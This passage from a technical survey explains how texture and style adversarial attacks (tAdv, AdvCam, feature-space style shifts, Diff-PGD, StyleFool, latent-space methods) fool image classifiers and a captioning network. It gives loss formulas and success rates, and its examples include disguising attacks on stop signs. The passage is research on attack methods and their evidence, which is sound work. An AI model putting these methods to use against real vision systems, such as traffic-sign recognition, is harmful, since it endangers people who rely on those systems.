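| DenseNet-121 | 99.72% |
| VGG-19 | 99.50% |

The spacing of the reported percentages suggests roughly 1,800 attacks per network. If so, tAdv failed about 36 times on ResNet-50 and about five times on DenseNet-121.

tAdv succeeded slightly more often against DenseNet-121 than against VGG-19, the network it also uses to measure texture. So the attack evidently doesn't need the texture and classification gradients to pass through the same filters, as they do when VGG-19 is the target.

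Elsewhere, the paper gives the same attack's success rate on ResNet-50 as 99.00% instead of 97.99%. The higher figure may count any wrong label, which would raise it slightly, but the difference hardly matters. It comes from a comparison with noise attacks, in which BIM fooled ResNet-50 every time and a well-known attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner succeeded on 98.85% of images. With full access to the gradients, nearly any competent attack gets close to 100%. tAdv's result still shows that the optimiser can reach a chosen label within 14 steps while mostly copying a texture.

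This is a fairly demanding test because the classes are dissimilar. Networks often confuse two breeds of terrier even without an attack, but a beacon and a nautilus have almost nothing in common. However, ten classes are only 1% of the ImageNet labels. Success could well be lower for classes without a distinctive surface, or for victim images that have no close neighbour in the target class.

### What the change looks like

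Subtracting the original photograph from the altered one leaves only the change. In Bhattad and colleagues' examples, the change is large and high-frequency, meaning that its values rise and fall within a few pixels, as they do in noise. Unlike noise, it has visible, repeated motifs that resemble a texture. The same team's colour attack, cAdv, instead shifts whole areas smoothly from one colour to another.

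The pattern comes from how tAdv measures texture. To change a Gram entry, the optimiser has to make two VGG-19 features more or less active in the same places. Each feature covers a patch of the picture, so neighbouring pixels have to change together, which the classifier's gradient alone does not require. Features in deeper layers cover larger patches, which ties the small motifs into larger arrangements.

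This probably explains how such a large change can go unnoticed. On a stone wall or a rough sea, extra fine texture looks like more of what is already there. On a clear sky it stands out, which is another reason to choose a source with similar smooth areas.

### Changing a caption instead of a label

The texture loss does not depend on the attacked network's output, so an attacker can replace the classifier with another kind of model. Bhattad and colleagues did this with an image captioning network, which describes a photograph in a sentence. The network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each place in the sentence. Choosing a word is therefore much like choosing a label, so cross-entropy can also push the network towards a particular word.

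Earlier attacks on captioning had replaced the whole caption. Bhattad and colleagues also tried to change just one or two chosen words, which is harder because the rest of the caption has to stay the same. They used photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. In one example, the original caption mentioned a stop sign on a pole. tAdv changed "stop sign" to "umbrella is", so the caption read "a umbrella is on a pole in front of a". The colour attack changed the same two words to "cat sitting".

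The caption's grammar is poor, but the edit is precise. The sign disappeared from the caption, while the pole stayed and the network still described the rest of the scene correctly. The classification results can't show this precision, because the label "nautilus" doesn't indicate whether the classifier still detects the beacon's other features.

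## How does AdvCam hide an attack in a chosen style?

AdvCam makes a large, visible change to one part of a picture and disguises it as something people would expect to find there. Duan and colleagues show a stop sign with what look like stains, snow or faded paint, and a classifier confidently gives each version a wrong label.

Like AdvCam, two older attacks on real objects, the adversarial patch and RP2, make large changes. But the patch has a garish pattern, RP2's marks resemble graffiti, and neither gives the attacker much control over what the pattern looks like. With AdvCam, the attacker chooses a victim image, a region of it and a texture source, such as a photograph of rust, and an optimiser then repaints the region.

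### The objective

AdvCam minimises

L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_adv

The first three terms keep the result looking ordinary, and the adversarial loss pushes the classifier towards an error. Duan and colleagues change only λ, usually between 1,000 and 10,000. For the other settings, they follow *Deep Photo Style Transfer* (Luan, Paris and colleagues, 2017), whose method gives one photograph the look of another, for example by turning day into night.

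AdvCam's style loss is the texture loss of ordinary style transfer, in which each Gram matrix covers a single layer. Duan and colleagues describe the style layers as all the convolutional layers of the feature extractor, but they also say that their experiments use the same layers as Luan and colleagues, who used only five of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers. If the second statement is right, AdvCam and tAdv measure texture at the same five layers.

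**The mask.** A mask M marks the chosen region with ones and the rest of the picture with zeros. After every step, AdvCam restores the original pixels outside the region:

x′ ← M · x′ + (1 − M) · x

Here x is the original and x′ the altered image. Everything outside the region therefore stays identical to the original, however strong the attack.

The mask may cause a problem for the style loss, because the published formula compares Gram matrices of the whole picture. Suppose one Gram entry is 100 for the texture source and 20 for the victim image, and the region covers a tenth of a fairly uniform picture. The area outside the region contributes about 18, which the optimiser can hardly change. The region would have to contribute the other 82 to reach 100, but a piece of the texture source that size contributes only about 10. The optimiser would therefore push the style in the region towards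 roughly eight times the right strength.

Luan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the features by a mask before computing the Gram matrices, so that sky is compared only with sky. Duan and colleagues may have done the same, but their paper doesn't mention it.

**Content.** The content loss is also the one from ordinary style transfer, computed at a deep layer (conv4_2 in Luan and colleagues' method).

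Duan and colleagues call the content loss optional when the region is small and contains nothing in particular. The mask already protects the rest of the picture, so the content loss matters only inside the region. On a blank stretch of wall, it would mainly pull the new pattern back towards plain plaster. But if the region includes the symbol on a traffic sign, using the style loss alone could paint over the symbol.

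The content loss probably also makes the attack harder, because it holds deep features close to their original values and classifiers use similar features to recognise the object. This conflict should be especially strong in Duan and colleagues' experiments, where the attacked classifier was itself a VGG-19.

The smoothness loss is the total variation described earlier, with exponent b = 1. This version allows sharp edges, so it suits disguises such as stains or labels, which may need a crisp border. Duan and colleagues note that the term can't improve much if the victim image and the texture source are both already smooth, but they still recommend it for printed attacks, where it helps the pattern survive being photographed.

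Luan and colleagues used a stricter method to keep a picture realistic, allowing each small patch to change only by a simple recolouring so that edges could not move or bend. AdvCam's published objective has no such term, perhaps because adding stains or rust requires new edges.

### The push towards a wrong label

Write p_y for the probability of the correct label and p_t for that of the target class. The June 2020 revision by Duan and colleagues gives two forms of the adversarial loss:

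- untargeted: L_adv = log p_y
- targeted: L_adv = −log p_t + log p_y

The conference version reverses the signs and leaves out the second targeted term. Minimising that version would help the classifier, so it must be a misprint.

As the correct label's probability p_y drops from 0.9 to 0.01, the untargeted loss falls from about −0.1 to −4.6. The loss's gradient with respect to the correct label's raw score is 1 − p_y, so it is small when p_y is high and largest once the attack has succeeded. This may be one reason why λ has to be so large.

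The targeted form simplifies. A classifier turns raw scores z into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the same total, and that total cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another:

L_adv = log p_y − log p_t = z_y − z_t

So the loss is the gap between two raw scores, and its gradient with respect to those scores never shrinks, unlike the gradient in tAdv. Only λ limits the adversarial term. In several experiments, Duan and colleagues started with λ at 1,000 and raised it in steps of 1,000 until the attack worked.

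The targeted loss also ignores every label except the correct one and the target. If the correct label has a probability of 0.05, the target 0.20 and some third label 0.60, the loss is down to −1.4 but the attack has failed. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), an attack that uses a small patch of visible noise, also uses a gap between raw scores, but it pushes down whichever label currently scores highest, even if that is a third label.

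### What the optional terms add

Duan and colleagues tested what the content and smoothness losses contribute by building three groups of adversarial examples, with λ fixed at 2,000. The first group used only the adversarial and style losses, the second added the content loss, and the third also added the smoothness loss.

The content loss visibly preserved the original content in the traffic-sign example but made little difference to the table lamp. Duan and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be that a lamp can still be recognised by its outline, while recognising a traffic sign also depends on what is printed on it. Adding the smoothness loss made surfaces somewhat smoother, though they judged the improvement slight in every example.

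This evidence is thin because it consists of a few pictures judged by eye. It doesn't include success rates for the different versions, so it can't show whether the content loss weakened the attack. The experiment also tested the smoothness loss only in combination with the content loss, and the smoothness loss might have more effect without it. Every version included the style loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much the style itself contributes to the disguise.

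### Attacks beside the object

The region can be on or off the object. Duan and colleagues tried regions of different shapes and positions in two targeted attacks, one to get a backpack classified as a tank and the other to get a poncho classified as a traffic light. The attacks succeeded with high confidence whether the region was at the centre of the object or away from it.

They then placed the whole change in a carefully chosen part of the background:

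| Object in the picture | Where the attack is hidden | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Revolver | Price tag | "toilet tissue" |
| Blenheim spaniel | Flowers | "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) |
| Minivan | Posters on the wall behind it | "traffic light" |

The flower and poster disguises are the most convincing in the paper, because people expect flowers and posters to have busy patterns. They also leave the object untouched, so the dog looks the same as in the original photograph.

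Classifiers rely to some extent on an object's surroundings. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the object's own class. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier predict the background's class instead. These backgrounds were pieces of ordinary photographs and had not been optimised. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object.

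But AdvCam's backgrounds are optimised, so another explanation is possible. Karmon and colleagues put a square of noise covering about 2% of the picture near a corner, where it was unlikely to touch the main object. When they let the noise exceed the valid range of pixel values, the classifier chose the target class in 91% of their trials. The noise was not meaningful context, and shifting it by one pixel was enough to restore the original label with high confidence. So an attack can succeed from the background even if the classifier has learned no association with that background.

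The way many classifiers combine evidence helps to explain this. Karjauv (2026) explains in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that many modern networks in effect compute a score for every label at each position of a coarse grid, then average the scores over the grid. A position on the flowers therefore counts as much as one on the dog. Suppose the grid has 49 positions, the score for "spaniel" is 10 at each of the 20 positions on the dog, and all other scores are zero. The total for "spaniel" is 200. If an attacker raises the score for "bearskin" to 30 at 8 positions on the flowers, its total is 240 and "bearskin" wins, even though the scores for "spaniel" have not changed.

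VGG-19, the network that Duan and colleagues attacked, has separate weights for each position in its final layers instead of averaging in this way. The background still feeds into every score, though.

Meaningful context doesn't clearly explain the three examples. A price tag might conceivably suggest a shop, and so toilet paper, but flowers have no obvious connection with fur hats, nor posters with traffic lights. Karjauv did find "bearskin" responses in the backgrounds of some photographs, but military uniforms seem to have triggered them, as one would expect. Duan and colleagues don't report the obvious test, which is to add equally prominent flowers without the adversarial loss and see whether the label changes. Their examples show that changing the background alone can be enough to fool the classifier, but Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that classifiers rely on meaningful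 context.

### How the design differs from tAdv

Both attacks match Gram matrices and push a classifier towards a wrong label, but they differ in nearly every other choice:

| | tAdv | AdvCam |
|---|---|---|
| Usual texture source | Photograph of the target class | Any image whose style suits the scene |
| Area changed | Whole picture | Chosen region |
| Gram matrices | Pair neighbouring layers | Cover one layer at a time |
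| What preserves the object | Starting from the original and stopping early | Mask and content loss |
| Targeted push | Fades as the attack succeeds | Stays constant |

The choice of texture source probably matters most. In tAdv, the texture usually comes from the target class and may be evidence for that label. In AdvCam, rust on a stop sign is no evidence for "barbershop", one of the labels that Duan and colleagues targeted. When they studied how natural the images look, they took each texture source from the same class as the victim image, which should, if anything, support the correct label. AdvCam's adversarial loss therefore has to cause the error almost alone, and the style only limits what the result may look like.

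tAdv can spread texture into a clear sky, where it looks wrong. AdvCam changes only the region the attacker selects, so the sky stays unchanged unless the attacker includes it. However, a stain that stops abruptly at a straight edge of the region looks suspicious. A small region also gives the optimiser fewer pixels to change, so the attack may need a larger λ and a more conspicuous pattern.

tAdv is easier to run on thousands of pictures, because a nearest-neighbour search can choose the texture source and there is no region to select. AdvCam makes more sense for someone who cares about one particular object and can alter only part of it. Duan and colleagues did not test the two against each other.

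### Choosing the region and style by hand

The main limit Duan and colleagues acknowledge is that the attacker has to specify both the region and the style. They chose styles and positions at random in their large experiment, and warned that this might weaken both the disguise and the attack. Choosing well requires some understanding of the scene, for example that a wall might have posters on it.

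This also makes AdvCam hard to compare with other methods. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) left it out of their measurements in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, which presents an attack that imitates damage to traffic signs. They considered AdvCam tied to VGG-19, and it needs a style image for each target, with no clear rule for choosing one. The first reason seems overstated, because the network that measures style need not be the one under attack. The second is fair, since two teams could get quite different results from AdvCam by picking different styles.

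Duan and colleagues hoped that semantic segmentation, which labels the parts of a scene automatically, would replace the manual work. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*. They use a segmentation model to outline the main object and an image generator to add a second, less prominent object, the *carrier*, to the background. A text prompt still has to specify what the carrier is.

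Their attack then adjusts the whole picture, but each update has a fixed overall size, so the more it changes the carrier, the less it changes the main object. If the gradient has length 3 on the main object and 4 on the rest of the picture, the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the main object's part of the update is 3/5 of the full length. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 raises the total to √(5² + 12²) = 13, and the main object's part falls to 3/13. The main object still changes a little, whereas AdvCam's mask would leave it unchanged.

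The attack transfers better to other models when the carrier resembles the target class, and best when it belongs to that class. In the latter case, however, the picture contains an object of the target class, so it is debatable whether the classifier's label is wrong.

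## How else can an attack change texture or style?

tAdv and AdvCam both adjust pixels directly, so their loss functions have to keep the search away from ugly results. Other attackers adjust a small set of numbers that describe the picture's style, and a second network turns those numbers back into pixels. Still others use a generative model to keep the altered picture close to ordinary photographs.

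### Adaptive instance normalisation

The best-known attack on style numbers builds on a fast method of style transfer. Optimising a stylised picture pixel by pixel can take minutes. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the optimisation with a single pass through a network, which is nearly a thousand times faster. They describe the style of a picture by two numbers per feature channel, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its activity over all positions. To give picture x the style of picture y, their method (AdaIN for short) changes every activity in the channel:

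AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a channel that responds to brushstrokes has activities (0, 0, 4, 4) in a photograph, so its mean and standard deviation are both 2. In a painting full of brushstrokes, the channel's mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 1. The formula turns the photograph's activities into (5, 5, 7, 7). The channel is now active everywhere, but it is still most active in the same places, which preserves the photograph's layout.

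The result is a set of feature maps, which a second network, the *decoder*, turns into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. Matching means and standard deviations determines only the diagonal entries of a Gram matrix, but they got similar results when they trained the decoder with a Gram loss.

### The feature-space attack

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, turned this method into an attack. In the default version, the new means and standard deviations don't come from a second picture. An optimiser chooses them to make the classifier fail:

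1. The encoder, which is VGG-19 up to the first layer of its fourth group, turns the photograph into 512 feature maps.
2. The attacker multiplies the mean of each channel by one factor and its standard deviation by another.
3. The decoder turns the altered maps into a picture.
4. The classifier labels the picture. Back-propagation through the classifier and the decoder gives the gradient for all 1,024 factors, and the attacker adjusts them and returns to step 2.

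Written out, an activity x becomes

x′ = e^a · (x − μ) + e^b · μ

where a and b are separate for each channel and must stay between −ε and ε. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, an earlier version of the same paper with a long appendix, set ε to ln 1.5 for untargeted attacks and ln 2 for targeted ones. An untargeted attack can therefore multiply each mean and standard deviation by anything from 2/3 to 1.5, and a targeted attack by anything from 1/2 to 2.

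For the channel with activities (0, 0, 4, 4), the extreme untargeted settings give:

| Mean | Standard deviation | New activities |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | (0, 0, 6, 6) |
| × 1.5 | × 2/3 | (1.67, 1.67, 4.33, 4.33) |
| × 2/3 | × 1.5 | (−1.67, −1.67, 4.33, 4.33) |

The first setting strengthens the feature where it already occurs, and the second also adds it where it was absent. The third requires negative activities, which VGG-19 never produces at this layer, so no picture has exactly these features.

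**The content loss** discourages feature changes that the decoder can't render faithfully. Xu and colleagues run the decoded picture through the encoder again and measure how far its features are from the intended ones. A large distance pushes the optimiser towards a change that the decoder can render. Unlike AdvCam's content loss, this one doesn't refer to the original picture. Instead, two constraints protect the original content: the formula can't move a feature from one place to another, and ε limits the factors.

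Xu and colleagues also trained the decoder differently, using pairs of images from the same class on the assumption that these share their content and differ only in style. The assumption is crude because two photographs of spaniels may also differ in pose and background. But training on these pairs meant that the decoder learned only from photographs, which probably helps its output look like a photograph.

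**Decoder error** changes the picture even without an attack. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the 2020 version gives L2 distances from the original photographs of 9.24 for a noise attack, 54.89 for the untargeted feature-space attack, and 44.67 for pictures that the researchers only encoded and decoded. Most of the feature-space attack's distance comes from the decoder, though Xu and colleagues rightly stress that their attack moves pixels much further than noise attacks do while the picture still looks natural.

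### Free shifts and prototype styles

Xu and colleagues call the version with free factors *feature augmentation*. In their second version, *feature interpolation*, the attacker can set the new means and standard deviations to any weighted average of those from several prototype images. If a channel has a mean of 1 in one prototype and 5 in another, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give a mean of 4. The same weights apply to all 512 channels, so an attacker with ten prototypes controls at most 20 numbers (ten weights for the means and ten for the standard deviations).

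Only the second version, interpolation, copies a style from reference images, as tAdv and AdvCam do. Free shifts need no reference image and can only rescale features the encoder already detects in the photograph. If a channel is zero everywhere, its mean and standard deviation are also zero, and multiplying them changes nothing. Interpolation can activate such a channel and add a pattern that the photograph lacked. But it does not limit how far the new statistics may lie from the victim image's own, so the result depends on choosing sensible prototypes.

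Xu and colleagues report that both versions perform similarly, and they used free shifts for their main results. In the pictures they compared by eye, changing only the means mostly altered the background and overall colour tone, while changing only the standard deviations altered object shapes and relative colours. Shallow encoders mainly changed colours, and deeper ones also changed textures and outlines. "Style" in this attack is therefore broader than texture, and the attack is partly a colour attack.

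### Results on ImageNet

The researchers attacked 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with full access to the classifier's gradients. In their comparisons with other unrestricted attacks, the untargeted attack succeeded every time on an ordinary ResNet-50. The harder test used a model protected by adversarial training and by extra layers that remove noise from its feature maps. The table shows the model's accuracy, and the noise attack listed there is PGD, a close relative of BIM.

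| Pictures | Untargeted test | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 61.25% | 61.25% |
| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 64.00% | 64.68% |
| PGD noise | 12.50% | 42.60% |
| Feature-space attack | 1.25% | 11.41% |

The second row is a control. Decoding greatly changes the pixels but doesn't lower accuracy, so the errors come from the shifted statistics.

The targeted test is more informative than the fall to 1.25% that Xu and colleagues emphasise, because the model's developers had evaluated it only against targeted attacks and untargeted noise already defeats it on most pictures. In the targeted test, the defence holds up fairly well against noise, but the feature-space attack still gets past it. The model therefore has little protection against this kind of change. However, the noise in that test changed pixels by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest change in the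 feature-space pictures was about 0.89. Because the changes differed so much in size, the experiment can't show that classifiers are more sensitive to style than to noise.

A detector built to spot adversarial noise also did poorly on the feature-space pictures. On ImageNet, it flagged 99.4% of the PGD pictures but only 25.3% of the feature-space ones, hardly more than the 19.2% of untouched photographs it flagged by mistake.

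In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, Xu and colleagues trained one network on tAdv's texture attack and another on their own feature-space attack. Training on textures cut tAdv's success rate from 100% to 66%, but the feature-space attack still succeeded 96% of the time. Training on the feature-space attack cut its success rate to 73% and left tAdv's at 93%. Surprisingly, training on textures also cut the success rate of PGD noise from 99.6% to 62.5%. Xu and colleagues call the study preliminary, and images that small hold little texture, but the results suggest that copying a texture and shifting channel statistics exploit rather different weaknesses.

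### Diff-PGD

If someone adds a little noise to an odd-looking picture and lets a diffusion model remove it, the result usually looks more like a natural photograph. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, built this cleaning step into PGD and called the result Diff-PGD. Each round works as follows:

1. Add some noise to the current picture and let the diffusion model remove it.
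2. Show the cleaned picture to the classifier.
3. Trace the classifier's loss back through the cleaning step to the uncleaned picture.
4. Move each pixel value by 2 steps on the 0–255 scale in the direction that favours an error, staying within 16 steps of the starting picture.

After ten rounds, the attacker cleans the picture once more and uses the result. If the attacker instead ran ordinary PGD and cleaned the picture only at the end, the cleaning would remove most of the attack. When Xue and colleagues put a cleaning step in front of ResNet-50, ordinary PGD succeeded 35% of the time, and the cleaned pictures from Diff-PGD succeeded 72% of the time.

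The third step takes a lot of time and memory because it needs gradients through several passes of a large network. In one setting, a picture took about 8 seconds and 18 GB of graphics memory. Xue and colleagues also tried a shortcut that treats the cleaning step as if it only multiplied the gradient by a constant. The shortcut halved the time and cut memory to about 4 GB, and the attack still succeeded on 99.6% of pictures.

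### Style first, attack second

Basic Diff-PGD copies no texture and keeps its changes within a size limit. Xue and colleagues also made a style-based variant for the same task as AdvCam. They consider AdvCam's style and adversarial losses hard to balance, so their variant handles the two steps separately. It first runs style transfer on the chosen region, using Gram matrices and a content loss but no adversarial loss, and then runs Diff-PGD on the stylised region. The diffusion model also repairs some faults left by the style transfer. In one example, the texture came only from the door of a red car, and the result wasn't convincing until the diffusion model added detail.

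With this order, the style and the attack are separate changes. The style makes the region look like rust or red paint, and a second, much smaller change fools the classifier. The style may not contribute to the error at all, because Diff-PGD succeeds nearly every time on ResNet-50 without it. In AdvCam, by contrast, the optimiser can use the style pattern itself to push towards the wrong label.

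Xue and colleagues claim better results than AdvCam, but for stylised pictures the evidence is a set of examples. AdvCam's examples have visible digital artefacts, and Diff-PGD's look cleaner. The paper has no table of success rates for this comparison, and its survey of 87 people compared basic Diff-PGD with PGD noise, not with AdvCam. The diffusion step may well give better-looking pictures, but readers can't tell from the paper how much better, or whether the two attacks were equally strong.

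Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, had already used the same order against video classifiers, which label the action in a short clip. They chose not to extend AdvCam directly, explaining that on video, style transfer and the attack need very different learning rates and numbers of steps, and that a masked region changes as the actor moves.

StyleFool chooses the style image by colour. It reduces the first frame of the video clip and each candidate image to three main colours and looks for the closest match. In a targeted attack, it also prefers candidates that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class. It then stylises every frame with Gram, content and smoothness losses, plus a loss that penalises flicker between frames. It finishes with a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the top label and its score. The attacker adds random noise to the clip many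 times and uses the changes in score to estimate how to alter the clip to fool the classifier.

StyleFool succeeded on every clip within the limit of 300,000 queries. In the untargeted tests, half of the stylised clips already fooled the classifier before this last stage, so the style seems to cause much of the misclassification, unlike in the Diff-PGD variant. Some of these may be ordinary errors, because Cao and colleagues picked the clips at random and the classifiers mislabel between 12% and 38% of clips in these datasets even without an attack. In a later paper, Cao, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on StyleFool, concede that stylising every pixel makes a video less natural and the change easy to detect.

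Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use style transfer to help preserve a picture's own texture rather than bring in a foreign one. Their attack changes only the pixels along the picture's border. Earlier border attacks left a conspicuous frame, so Zhang and colleagues added a loss that keeps the deep features of the altered border close to those of the original border. The picture serves as its own style reference. The altered pictures scored 8.8% higher on structural similarity to the originals, a standard quality measure, than those from the best earlier border attack.

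### Latent-space attacks in 2026

Recent attacks often search inside an image generator. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a *latent code* of 4,096 numbers. The attack, LTA, adjusts this code for 150 steps so that a surrogate classifier mislabels the decoded picture, even after random resizing and cropping. Every ten steps, LTA blurs the accumulated change to the code, which suppresses small artefacts.

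LTA does not copy texture from a reference image. It has no texture source and no style loss, and its changes to the pixels are mostly broad and smooth. The approaches differ in what the attacker can adjust:

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Free values | Reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| tAdv | Every pixel | About 150,000 | Texture source |
| AdvCam | Pixels in a region | Depends on the region | Texture source |
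| Feature-space, free shifts | Channel means and deviations | 1,024 | None |
| Feature-space, interpolation | Weights of the prototypes | Two per prototype | Several prototypes |
| LTA | Latent code | 4,096 | None |

An optimiser that controls pixels directly can produce any picture, so tAdv and AdvCam rely on Gram matrices to make the change look like a texture. Channel statistics are much more restrictive because each factor acts on the whole picture at once. This makes it hard to build up noise at individual pixels or to erase an object. A latent code lies in between, because each value mainly affects one small patch. LTA can therefore change different parts of the picture separately, but it also has enough freedom to spoil the picture.

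LTA penalizes pixel changes above 16 steps on the 0–255 scale, but this soft limit isn't very effective. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps, already above the limit. Decoder error is again part of the reason, since encoding and decoding alone produces a change of about 13 steps. Training the decoder on natural images evidently doesn't guarantee natural-looking results either. In a small test with eight people, viewers took only 19% of LTA's pictures for originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs.

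*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search further. It adds noise to the latent code over 20 of the diffusion model's 50 steps, splits the noisy code into coarse and fine parts, and changes only the coarse part. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the decoder produces the picture. An extra loss keeps the result perceptually close to the original. The main technical advance is a diffusion process that can run exactly backwards, so the computer can recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. This cuts peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB.

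IDATA doesn't copy a texture either. Pan and colleagues leave the fine part alone because it holds local texture, which they consider too fragile to be useful on other models. tAdv's changes, by contrast, are mostly fine patterns. Texture can still change under IDATA, because the diffusion model and the decoder fill in the details and may do so differently when the coarse part changes.

Some attacks still copy a style from a reference image. *STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, Financial Cryptography 2026) optimises the pixels with a Gram-matrix style loss and the usual content and smoothness losses, and adds a term that compares outlines with those of the original. Its adversarial loss is new. At each step, STAR searches for a small nearby change that would weaken the attack, then adjusts the picture so that the attack works even with that change. This is meant to produce an error that doesn't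 depend on the exact details of one surrogate. The reference image is an artwork, and Luo and colleagues want its style to be visible in the result, so STAR's pictures should pass for stylised art rather than ordinary photographs.

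## Does the added texture itself change the prediction?

A texture attack could fool a classifier in two ways. The texture itself might change the prediction. For example, a nautilus pattern in a photograph of a beacon could raise the probability of "nautilus" because the classifier learned to associate that pattern with the animal. Alternatively, the adversarial loss might produce an ordinary perturbation, much like the one in a noise attack, and the texture might only make it harder to see.

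The texture could be both evidence and a disguise in the same picture, but the two explanations predict different results. If the texture is evidence, it should sometimes change the label without any adversarial loss, and textures from the target class should work better than others. If it is a disguise, any busy pattern should work.

### tAdv without the adversarial loss

Setting β to zero removes the adversarial loss from tAdv. The optimiser then gets no information about the attacked network. VGG-19 supplies every gradient, and the only link to the target class is the texture source, here the nearest photograph of that class. Bhattad and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 at four texture weights:

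| Texture weight α | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success with β = 0 | 25.00% | 99.61% | 98.55% | 95.92% |

At face value, this strongly supports the evidence explanation. ResNet-50 had labelled all these photographs correctly when they were unaltered, so the success rate without any change would be zero.

However, the last three figures are identical to those in the next row of the same table, where β is 0.0001. With roughly 1,800 attacks per setting, the number of successes would have to match in all three cases. The paper doesn't explain this. A copying error seems at least as likely as the possibility that such a small adversarial loss makes no difference once the texture weight is high, since at α = 250 it raises success from 25.00% to 99.88%.

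There is further reason to doubt the high figures. With β at zero, α multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which doesn't change which pictures have a low loss. A larger α would make plain gradient descent take longer steps, but L-BFGS sets its steps from the estimated curvature of the loss, which grows by the same factor, so the effect should largely cancel. The four numbers should therefore be similar, unless the step limits or stopping rules depended on the size of the loss.

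The high figures are also hard to reconcile with the result on ResNet-152. At α = 1,000, a single round of tAdv with a small adversarial loss caused errors on that network only 19% of the time. If the texture alone had changed ResNet-50's prediction in 96% of cases, without using its gradients, it should have worked on a larger network of the same design too.

So 25% looks like the most believable of the four results. If so, texture alone produces the target class about a quarter of the time, and the adversarial loss accounts for most of the rest. Bhattad and colleagues published their code, so someone could check this by rerunning the β = 0 row.

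Even the 25% success rate may overstate how often *visible* texture changes the label. As Nakano pointed out for style transfer, an optimiser can lower a texture loss through network features that mean nothing to people. Some of the successes may be adversarial examples against VGG-19 that transfer to ResNet-50. Adding the texture by image quilting, which uses no network, would avoid this problem.

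### Does the texture have to come from the target class?

With the adversarial loss switched on (α = 250 and β = 0.001), Bhattad and colleagues compared their three kinds of texture source on three networks:

| Texture source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 99.67% | 99.72% | 96.16% |
| Any image of the target class | 99.72% | 99.89% | 99.94% |
| Nearest image of the target class | 97.99% | 99.72% | 99.50% |

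On ResNet-50, the texture of an arbitrary image works slightly better than that of the nearest target-class image. An attacker can make the model classify a beacon as a nautilus using a texture unrelated to nautiluses, as the disguise explanation predicts. The nearest image probably does a little worse because its texture changes the picture least.

VGG-19 is the exception. Attacks on it fail about 70 times in 1,800 with an arbitrary texture source, but about once with an arbitrary source from the target class. The attacks also use VGG-19 to measure texture, so matching a target-class image moves the classifier's own features towards that class, while matching an unrelated image may move them in a less helpful direction.

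Together, the results show that the adversarial loss can cause the error with almost any texture. Target-class texture can probably cause it without the adversarial loss, but much less reliably. At tAdv's usual settings, the texture seems mostly to disguise the perturbation, though it sometimes helps cause the error.

 A more sensitive test would lower β until attacks began to fail, and check whether target-class textures kept working for longer.

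### Pictures with the texture of another class

Ordinary style transfer tests this more cleanly because it has no adversarial loss. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer matched one of the two, ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the earlier paper's conclusion. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They argue that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts.

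This dispute has limited relevance to texture attacks, because an attacker who matches a Gram matrix copies small contours as well as surface patterns.

The 77.9% leaves out every picture that the network labelled as neither class. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50 gave one of the two classes for 65.8% of the same pictures, and that 78.6% of those answers followed the texture. ResNet-50 therefore gave the texture's class for about 52% of all the pictures, compared with about 6% expected from guessing among the 16 categories. Copying a texture is enough to produce the texture's class about half the time, at least in pictures far more obviously stylised than tAdv's.

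Much of this effect comes from the background. When the experimenters removed the texture outside the object, the share of all pictures classified as the texture's class fell from 52% to 22%. tAdv also adds texture to the background, which may help it. AdvCam would not have this advantage if its region were confined to the object.

### PatchAttack

The best evidence that class textures can cause targeted errors comes from Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*. Their attack pastes small textured squares onto a photograph and never uses the attacked classifier's gradients. They first built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

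1. For each training photograph, they used a heat map to find the regions that mattered most to VGG-19's prediction, and masked out the rest.
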